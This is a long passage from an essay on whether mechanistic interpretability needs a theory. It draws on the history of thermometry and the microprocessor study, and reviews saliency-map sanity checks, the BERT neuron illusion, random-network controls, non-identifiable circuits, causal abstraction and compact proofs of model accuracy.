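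Exploration can also expose the limits of a trusted theory. In the 1950s Edwin Land, whose work Ribe and Steinle also describe, superimposed two black-and-white slides of the same scene, projecting one in red light and the other in white. Standard colour theory predicted shades of pink, but viewers saw nearly all the colours of the scene. Land tried 22 variations on the experiment, then moved on to collages of coloured paper. He adjusted the lighting so that a white patch in one collage and a green patch in another sent identical light to the eye, but the patches still looked white and green. The perceived colour depended on how much light each surface reflected, which the eye estimates by comparing neighbouring areas.

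Exploratory experiments on the same phenomenon can still lead to incompatible theories. After Hans Christian Ørsted discovered in 1820 that electricity and magnetism interact, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday both did exploratory experiments. Ampère based his theory on action at a distance and Faraday based his on fields, as Steinle recounts in a book on the two men.

The philosopher Ian Hacking held that whether theory or experiment comes first varies between sciences and between stages of the same science. He also asked, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* explains, how we can tell a valid result from an artefact of the apparatus. Part of his answer was that microscopes relying on quite different physical processes show the same structures, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all produced the same error.

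Interpretability researchers can use this reasoning when a probe and an intervention agree, as long as the two methods are independent. In the Othello study they were not independent enough, because Li and colleagues used the probe to make the board edits that were meant to support it, and both the probe and the edits relied on the labels black and white.

### How thermometers became trustworthy

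Measuring temperature poses a similar problem to measuring features. To show that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, you have to compare its volume with the temperature, which requires a thermometer you already trust. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists resolved this circularity.

The people who first studied temperature began with their senses, which are good enough to tell ice from boiling water. Early thermometers mostly matched what people felt, so people came to trust them, and later trusted them over the senses where the two conflicted. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while a thermometer gives a single reading.

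To put numbers on a thermometer's scale, scientists needed events that always happen at the same temperature. Boiling seemed a good choice until Jean-André De Luc found that water with the air removed could get well above its usual boiling point without boiling. The temperature of the steam above boiling water turned out to be steadier, so they used that instead.

With two fixed points, you can mark 0 and 100 on a thermometer and divide the space between them evenly. But different liquids then give different readings between the marks, and the fixed points aren't enough to determine which liquid is right. Water expands by about 4.3% between 0 and 100 degrees, but by only 1.2% in the first half of that range. Ignoring the expansion of the glass, a water thermometer would show about 28 when the temperature is 50. Just above freezing, it would read below zero, because water at first contracts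 as it warms.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found a test that required no theory of heat. He asked whether thermometers of the same type always agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different glass drifted apart at high temperatures, while air thermometers holding air at different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the new theory of heat engines to define temperature without referring to any substance. An ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂ satisfies

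Q₁ / Q₂ = T₁ / T₂

Thomson relied on Regnault's measurements of steam to develop his theory, which then made it possible to calculate small corrections to air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage starts from imperfect knowledge and uses it to produce something good enough to correct the earlier stages.

Interpretability researchers can use Regnault's method without first defining a feature. They can train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations from different random starts and check whether the dictionaries match. A mismatch means at least one dictionary is a poor guide to what the model contains. Matching dictionaries may still share a mistake, just as Regnault's air thermometers could have agreed on a distorted scale.

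The thermometer makers had an advantage at the start because they could build on people's sense of hot and cold, which was roughly right. A researcher who reads a list of inputs and decides what a neuron means is also relying on untrained judgement, but the labels black and white show that a bad guess can seem natural.

### Neuroscience methods on a microchip

The best case against exploration comes from an experiment on a machine that people already understand completely. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors. The chip powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical version powered an Atari games console. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

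An engineer would explain the chip at several levels. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and may send numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead towards this explanation.

They first disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game, and by the usual logic of such experiments, those that only Donkey Kong needed would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

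Damage to one part of a chip can break a single game even if the part isn't specific to that game. Suppose one game has to add 2 and 4 while starting up, and another has to add 3 and 1. In binary, 010 + 100 needs no carrying, but 011 + 001 does. A fault that stops the adder from carrying will therefore break only the second game, though carrying is a general part of addition. An experimenter who sees this has correctly found a part that the second game needs, but has learned almost nothing about what the part does.

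The other methods gave similar results. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five that Jonas and Kording show have no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions had rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A method for inferring how regions influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results, but missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some patterns tracked the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip processes information.

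Interpretability researchers use a counterpart of each of these methods when they delete components, look for inputs that make a neuron respond, and summarise activations with a dictionary of directions. Jonas and Kording's results suggest that such work can produce many true and repeatable findings without explaining the system. They write that better theories "could most obviously have helped", because anyone who knew that chips contain adders could have looked for one.

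### Does better access solve the problem?

Defenders of interpretability often reply that networks are much easier to study than brains. Chris Olah lists the advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and they know the strength of every connection. They can delete or edit any part of the network. Image networks reuse the same weights across a picture, so the early visual layers of one well-studied network have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human brain's primary visual area. Researchers can also all study the same network, so someone who reads about a car detector can examine the same neuron.

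These are large advantages over neuroscience, but most of them also applied to the simulated chip. Jonas and Kording had its complete wiring and could record every transistor and disable any of them, yet their analyses still didn't explain how the chip processed information.

Jonas and Kording lacked control over what the chip was computing. Starting up a game involves many operations at once, and they say they would have learned more from their deletions if they could have chosen the exact code running at the time. Interpretability researchers often have that control. They can isolate a single difference by swapping activations between a prompt about France and one about Italy, and Nanda and colleagues trained their network to do only modular addition.

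They also had relevant prior knowledge, equivalent to knowing about adders. Once they saw waves in the activations, they could use school trigonometry to work out an algorithm to test. The case supports both sides a little, because they found the clue by exploring and made sense of it with existing mathematics. Researchers may have no such mathematics for what a language model does when it plans or deceives.

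Many tools for explaining AI answer one narrow question, such as which words most influenced a decision. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that explaining how a complex system works as a whole calls for the coordinated strategies that the life sciences have used on similar problems. Researchers break a capacity into smaller functions, locate the parts responsible, intervene on them and try to put the system back together, revising their ideas as they go.

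Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image network. Olah and colleagues grouped the neurons in the first five layers by what they seemed to detect, then followed connections back from the curve detectors. Simple edge-like filters fed into detectors for lines and early curves, which combined into detectors for full curves. To check whether these neurons responded only to particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial images and found that colour and filling made no difference. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following the proposed algorithm. It responded very similarly to the original, which has more than 50,000 weights.

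The last step goes well beyond anything in the microchip study. Jonas and Kording themselves suggest that we understand part of a system when we can describe it accurately enough to replace it with an artificial component. The curve circuit comes close to that standard, but *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* suggests that it may be an unusually easy case and that replacing a randomly chosen neuron could be much harder.

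Kästner and Crook also consider the objection that biologists still don't understand the brain. They answer that AI researchers know the training data and every learned weight, can run any experiment precisely, and can design networks that are easier to study. If researchers lack the right concepts, they can invent new ones, as biologists have done. Whether a network divides into understandable parts is a matter of degree, and they think only a serious attempt will show how far it does. Jonas and Kording's microchip study weakens the point about access, but not the other points. The chip did have understandable parts, and Jonas and Kording blamed the methods they had borrowed from neuroscience for failing to find them.

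### What the success stories leave out

Electricity and temperature are sciences that worked out, which is why people write books about them. Suppose nine out of ten successful sciences began with exploratory experiments. To learn whether exploring raises a field's chances, you also need to know how many failures began that way:

change in the odds of success = (share of successes that explored first) / (share of failures that explored first)

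If the second share is also nine out of ten, the ratio is 1 and the exploratory start is not evidence either way. Nobody has a reliable count of the failures. Phrenologists spent decades comparing skull shapes with people's characters, but their careful collecting did not make up for categories that matched nothing in the brain. Examples of theory coming first have the same bias, since people remember general relativity and forget most of the elegant theories that failed.

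Unfinished fields give a fairer picture because nobody chose them for their success. In neuroscience, recording methods have improved greatly over the past decade, yet Ba, Matias and Tolooshams (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that a theory linking computation to intelligent behaviour "remains elusive". *A dynamical perspective* likens the microprocessor study to the situation of biologists who measure gene activity in single cells, who have plenty of data but, in many cases, no satisfying account of the networks that regulate genes.

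The historical cases also moved slowly. About two and a half centuries separate the first crude thermometers from Thomson's scale, and water boiled the same way throughout. Developers replace AI models much faster. Some findings carry over to new models, as induction heads did, but the importance of induction heads changes in larger models, so researchers have to keep checking whether earlier findings hold.

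So the history is good evidence that a science can make progress before it has a theory, but not that interpretability will do so in time to be useful for safety. Researchers can get better evidence by testing their methods on machines that people already understand, as Jonas and Kording proposed. For example, someone could build a network by hand to carry out a known algorithm, give it to colleagues who don't know what it does, and see whether they can recover the algorithm with their usual tools.

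## How can experiments mislead when no theory says what counts as an explanation?

Interpretability researchers need tests on networks with known algorithms because they have few other ways to find out that they are wrong. In most of machine learning, public benchmarks reveal mistakes. Someone with an idea for a better image classifier can measure its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and drop the idea if it scores poorly, however good it sounded. With benchmarks to check their results, people can work quickly, cut corners on statistics and still produce something useful. But nobody has a benchmark for whether a person understands a network, and some researchers worry that their colleagues have copied the fast habits of machine learning without the benchmarks that make those habits safe.

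Networks with known algorithms can only partly make up for the lack of a theory. If researchers train a network in the normal way, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to use a particular algorithm, they know what a correct explanation should find, but the network may be unlike the ones they want to understand.

The best argument for calling the field premature is that, without a standard for rejecting explanations, researchers have to go by what looks convincing. A method that reliably produces convincing results can then spread whether or not the results are true. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this has happened repeatedly and that the field should get fewer resources. Its examples include saliency maps, a neuron in the language model BERT, and sparse autoencoders. Whether a theory would have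 helped depends on how each of these went wrong and how people found out.

### Saliency maps and random weights

Saliency maps show the danger clearly, although they are the sort of work from which Olah wanted to distinguish mechanistic interpretability. The simplest kind computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would change a classifier's score for a class such as "bird". A popular variant, Guided Backpropagation, discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

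If a saliency map shows what a classifier has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the input, and compared the maps along the way. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and from Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, hardly changed, even when none of the trained weights were left.

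They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as evidence for the network's answer. An ordinary edge detector, which doesn't use a network, produces similar pictures. By then, another team had built Guided Backpropagation into a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans.

Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed both tests, although AI Frontiers describes the result as if it applied to saliency maps in general. Maps from some other methods still looked like the bird after several rounds of randomisation, but their pattern of positive and negative values bore almost no relation to the original. These methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's own value. If the image is a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so the product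 there is 0 whatever the gradient is. The digit's shape therefore shows up even when the gradients are noise.

Researchers could discover this without a theory of explanation, because they only had to accept that an account of what a network learned should depend on what it learned. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the check as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues later used some mathematics to explain the pictures. In a simple one-layer network, a pixel's gradient depends on which of the units around it are active, and that pattern stays the same across a uniform area but changes at an edge.

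Later researchers have run the check on their own methods. The maps in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) passed, and those in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also changed a great deal when the weights were random. But a map can pass and still be wrong, since any method that reacts arbitrarily to the weights will also pass.

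### A neuron whose meaning depends on the dataset

To find out what a neuron does, researchers often read the inputs that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this with neurons in BERT's last layer in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect people asking what a song means. On sentences from Wikipedia, it seemed to detect historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

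The team then showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some contained the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's activations, and some contained sentences drawn at random. Two people judged each set without knowing whether it contained top sentences or ones drawn at random.

| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern |
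|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Almost any random direction does as well as BERT's neurons, which undermines the conclusion that the neurons have meanings. You would probably draw that conclusion if you compared the neurons only with the random sentences. The patterns also weren't stable, as each neuron had an average of 2.5 different ones across the study's four datasets.

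Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the illusion to how BERT represents sentences. Sentences with similar activations tend to have similar content, so the ones furthest along any direction are often close together and share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the group of sentences furthest along a given direction changes from one dataset to the next. They attribute part of the illusion to the people looking for patterns, who varied a lot in how many they found.

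The study doesn't rule out meaningful directions in BERT. For about 1.6% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. This would almost never happen by chance.

Better practice was again enough to expose the mistake, and the team's main advice is to test an interpretation on several datasets. To make sense of their results, they did need a new distinction, which they found by experimenting, between directions that track a concept everywhere and directions that track it only within one dataset. But there is no theory of how many datasets are enough, so an interpretation that holds on four may still fail on a fifth.

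### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can have tens of thousands of directions, too many for people to check by hand, so researchers have automated the checking. A language model reads passages in which a direction is active and writes a description of what they have in common. It is then given more passages with some words marked, and uses the description to judge whether the direction is active on those words. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the direction's interpretability score.

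In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored 100 directions from each autoencoder for interpretability. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where every word received new random numbers each time it appeared, which left nothing consistent to describe.

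Bricken and colleagues had already compared trained and random networks and found that their scores differed, but they used a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues also saw a clearer difference in their smallest models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. A researcher who generalized from the earlier control to larger models would have been wrong.

Heap and colleagues accept that the descriptions of the random networks may accurately capture the little that those networks compute. A random network still turns the word "papers" into the same numbers each time, and its later layers scramble those numbers without erasing them. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "papers", and in one untrained model it did. But it is a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

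To look for a difference that the score missed, they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different words:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where each p is one word's share of the direction's total activation in the passages that activate it most. A direction that responds only to "papers" has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has H = 3. In trained models H rose from layer to layer, as you would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models it stayed low. H is no use by itself, however, because the control made of pure noise had a high H as well. What set the trained model apart was that some of its directions had both a high H and a description that worked.

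You can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with some parts frozen close to their random starting values get almost the same interpretability score as fully trained ones. So the score is also a poor guide to how much the autoencoder has learned.

The missing theory matters more in this case. A random control was enough to show that the score was inadequate, but researchers can't use one to choose a replacement. For that, they need to say what they want from a feature. They might want it to be abstract, for which activating on many different words is a rough stand-in, or they might want it to have a causal effect on the output.

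### Treating an explanation as an estimate

Researchers who use random controls also have to decide how big a difference should count. In 2009, a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity correlated with the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many points that some will match by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

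*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and an explicit alternative to rule out. The simplest alternative is that a random network would have given an equally good result. You run the whole analysis on the trained network and on many random ones, then compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

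If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get p just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment trained probes to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but a statistical test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 copies with random weights on any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and a probe can presumably learn which patterns go with praise. When the probes had to identify parts of speech instead, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

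Some findings pass the test. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The model's initial list of numbers for each word already explained about 45% of the variation. When the researchers kept those lists but randomised all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, while in the trained model it ended up clearly higher. Unlike the control for BERT, this one keeps the trained word lists, so it suits claims about what the later layers add.

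*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the field's better methods so far have been statistical fixes of this kind, invented one case at a time. That is its reply to people who think the field simply needs better methods and might see all this as a distraction. Researchers who care only about usefulness need controls too, since a method can look useful until someone compares it with a simple baseline. AI Frontiers reports, for example, that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Researchers can plot something odd without first running 100 random networks, but they should run them before announcing what the plot means.

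### Many explanations that pass the same tests

More data will reduce an estimate's margin of error, but it won't help researchers choose between incompatible explanations that would all fit perfectly however much data they collected. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computes XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. You can compute this by checking that A or B is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking for A without B and for B without A. Both methods always give the same answers, so you would have to look inside a network to find out which one it uses.

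The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues listed every circuit, meaning every subset of the neurons and connections that links inputs to output, and tested whether each one still computed XOR when everything else was deleted. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. Then they counted the ways to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. Each circuit allowed about 536 assignments on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

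They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that might implement each one. This test was stricter, because swapping activations between runs, as with Paris and Rome, had to change the answer exactly as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to the network's neurons.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the method that starts with algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search all of a larger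 network that recognised handwritten digits, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These numbers make the disagreement look bigger than it sometimes is. In another XOR network of the same size, the team tested 56 formulas and four passed. All four are built from "A and B" and "A or B", and two of them are

not (A and B), and (A or B)

not ((A and B) or not (A or B))

The second is the first with the negations moved around. Both use the same neurons, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. Most people would call them one algorithm written in two ways, and they differ much less than the clock and pizza methods of modular addition do. The disagreement about location is more serious, because either of two neurons could be the one that computes "A or B".

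*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which comes from the same research group, has a simpler example of why this happens and what can be done about it. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into a left neuron and a right neuron, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron is enough by itself. One researcher deletes the right neuron, sees that nothing changes and announces that the left neuron is the circuit. Another deletes the left neuron and announces the opposite. Forcing one neuron at a time to 1 shows that both are wrong:

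| Experiment | Whole network | "Only the left neuron matters" | "Only the right neuron matters" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 0, left neuron forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, right neuron forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that includes both neurons gets every row right. More generally, you can write the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

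where D measures how far apart the two answers are. The problem is identifiable if one explanation has a lower L than all the others. Adding questions, such as what happens when you force a neuron to 1, can only shrink the set of explanations that get everything right. If several remain, a researcher should report all of them.

Another experiment solves the problem in this example, but the example is easy because we already know where the two pathways are. In a large model, a backup may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. The XOR network also shows that interventions aren't always enough, because all 159 of its matches passed the swapping test.

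Interventions can mislead in a different way. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that an edit to a model's activations may produce the expected answer by switching on a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which they called an illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under that definition. They also thought that the illusions Makelov and colleagues had seen in practice came from how they trained and evaluated the method. More experiments could settle that second point, but the two sides would have to agree on what an explanation is for before they could settle what should count as an illusion. A standard of explanation would help most with that question.

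### When does it matter that an explanation isn't unique?

Having two explanations for one thing is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different quantities but predict the same results. The two XOR formulas with negations in different places are similar. If no experiment could distinguish two explanations, you can use whichever is more convenient.

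Experiments can mislead when several explanations fit every result so far but predict different results for an experiment nobody has done. If researchers only want to predict what a network will do on inputs like the ones they tested, any of these explanations will do. But the predictions may differ for a new kind of input, so researchers should test an explanation on inputs they didn't use to find it. In one case AI Frontiers describes, DeepMind researchers worked for months to identify parts of the Chinchilla model that seemed to carry out a certain task, but those parts performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

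Suppose instead that you want to make the network with the left and right neurons output 1. Forcing the left neuron to 1 is enough, and it doesn't matter that the right one would also have worked. To stop the network from ever outputting 1, you have to disable both. A researcher who removes only the left neuron will notice the failure, since the output doesn't change. But if the right neuron became active only in unusual situations, the removal might pass every test and fail later. A monitor that reads only the left neuron also works only as long as the two neurons agree.

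Non-uniqueness most weakens claims that a network has no other way of doing something. To show that a model can't deceive its users through some second route, researchers need to know about every route. One circuit that explains the behaviour they saw isn't enough, however well it passed its tests, and they can't use random controls and extra datasets to establish that their list of routes is complete.

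## What would a theory add, and how far have attempts got?

Random controls and extra datasets can expose a bad explanation, but an explanation can pass these tests and still be wrong or incomplete. Several groups have tried to define what makes an explanation correct or complete. Some want it to match the network step by step. Others judge it mainly by what it allows someone to prove or predict.

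### Matching an algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is a step-by-step standard. In one example task, the input is four symbols in two pairs, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. For A A B C the answer is no, because only the left pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair and compares the results.

Suppose a researcher thinks some part of a network stores the result for the left pair. They can run the network on D E F F, where the left pair doesn't match, and copy that part's activations into a run on A A B C. When they make the same change in the algorithm, neither pair counts as matching, so its answer becomes yes. The network should now answer yes too, although it normally answers no to both inputs. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap. In practice, researchers report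 the percentage of swaps on which the two agree.

The network may spread the result for the left pair over many neurons, so researchers usually change coordinates before swapping. As Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they choose a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations, assign some of the new coordinates to each step of the algorithm, make the swap there and convert back:

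h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h), φ(g)))

Here h comes from the run on A A B C and g from the run on D E F F. Most researchers restrict φ to a linear map, roughly a rotation, which amounts to assuming that features are directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without the restriction any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, provided that:

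- the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, as all finite strings of text do;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has room to lay out the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network does the task correctly.

The swaps must also use only values that real inputs could produce. Most of these conditions are easy for a language model to meet, though a few architectures may be unable to produce every output.

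This happens because φ can act as a second computer. The activations identify the input, so φ can recover the input, run the algorithm itself and write the results into its new coordinates. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can output whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer, so the match is perfect even though the map, not the network, implements the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues trained maps to test whether the ones proved to exist could be found in practice. On a numerical version of the pairs task, a flexible map gave more than 80% agreement between the proposed algorithm and a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm for this task had a single inner step,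 which recorded the order of the names. Only the two largest models learn the task during training, but flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to random-weight models of every size.

The maps didn't always work. One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first symbol before computing the answer, never got much above 50% agreement, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. Another test failed when they applied a map to names that weren't in its training data. Testing on held-out data is therefore a useful check, but other maps passed it, so passing isn't enough.

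With linear maps, by contrast, agreement in the largest model rose roughly as the model learned the task, which suggests that the model stores the order of the names as a direction. Sutter and colleagues lean towards that reading but admit that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have been computing part of the answer.

The Othello researchers had the same trouble with a probe that did its own computation. Causal abstraction has this problem with the map instead of the probe. To decide which maps to allow, you need to know how networks represent things, so this standard of explanation can't be completed until we have a theory of representation. The "learning mechanics" that Simon and colleagues hope for would supply the missing restriction on maps if it could predict the form of a network's representations from its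 training.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation?

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to define the field as the search for explanations with four properties. They are about the network itself (model-level), refer to things that really exist inside it (ontic), trace how causes produce effects (causal-mechanistic), and could be shown to be wrong (falsifiable).

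They also separate two meanings of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some set of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's actual activations. Two methods of computing XOR can both be behaviourally faithful to a network that uses only one of them, and the stricter definition is meant to distinguish the method the network uses from the other.

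An exact copy of the network would fully meet this requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress the data it accounts for, so that it is shorter than the data but still lets someone reconstruct or predict them. They add that compression isn't sufficient, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it. So the definition still depends on a judgement about what helps people understand, and on a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

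Comparing the explanation with the activations is harder. An explanation of the pairs task refers to a matching pair, while a layer of the network contains a list of numbers, so one has to be translated into the other. Sutter and colleagues have shown that a flexible translation can hide a great deal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have made the goal clearer, but experimenters still need a rule for which translations are acceptable.

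### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

You can avoid some of this by asking what an explanation is good for. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove that a network is at least so accurate. A proof has the form

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

and a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a higher b. Running the network on every input always gives the exact answer, but the proof is enormous and takes no understanding. Writing b = 0 takes no work and is useless.

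They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and a single attention head, to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. Ordinary interpretability methods revealed a simple strategy. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

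This knowledge shortens the proof. In the sequence 5, 9, 2, 7, for example, the largest number is 9 and the last is 7. Gross and colleagues show that the network must get this sequence right if it gets a set of simpler ones right. The simpler sequences keep the 9 and the final 7 and fill the other places with copies of one number, as in 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers, instead of all 16.8 million sequences. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size to avoid checking these sequences one by one.

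| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee drops because the interpretation leaves things out, and a proof has to assume that the omitted parts do as much harm as possible. Where attention depended more purely on size, the guarantees were generally higher for proofs of the same length. That is a good sign for the method, since explanations that leave out less score higher. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, points out that the method can grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, however people found it.

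The obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the leftover error. Suppose ten components each contribute an unexplained error of size 1, in an unknown direction. If the directions are unrelated, the total will typically be about 3, because the errors partly cancel. A proof that can't rule out the worst case must allow for a total of 10, which later layers may amplify. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem inside their single attention head, whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The error was small when they simplified the product, but when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the bound was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee became worthless.

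They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors cancel in practice. If so, a person could understand everything important about a network and still have no short proof. The method would then be too strict a test of understanding, even if its guarantees were useful. Gross and colleagues also concede that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about these networks.

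### Estimates that don't rely on samples

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, seeks a good estimate instead of a guarantee. Its researchers treat two errors as unrelated until someone finds a reason not to. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), for example, Wu tries to estimate how much probability a network gives to the largest of its inputs, instead of proving a minimum.

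Running a network on random inputs gives an estimate of its accuracy. ARC wants a "mechanistic estimate", deduced from the network's structure instead. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one of its researchers admits that "mechanistic" has no clear definition, but offers the rule of thumb that one should never assume unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

His example is estimating how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. A number scores +1 if that count is even and −1 if it is odd. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers, and 540 score +1 and 460 score −1, for a total of 80. Sampling divides the 80 by 1,000 to get an average of 0.08, which implies that about 54% of all the numbers score +1. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the scores balance and are unrelated to each other, so it applies the 80 only to the numbers you checked. It divides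 the 80 by 2³⁰, and its estimate stays almost exactly at 50%. If the numbers did have a bias, this estimate would be bad, and ARC would look for the structure responsible and add it as "advice".

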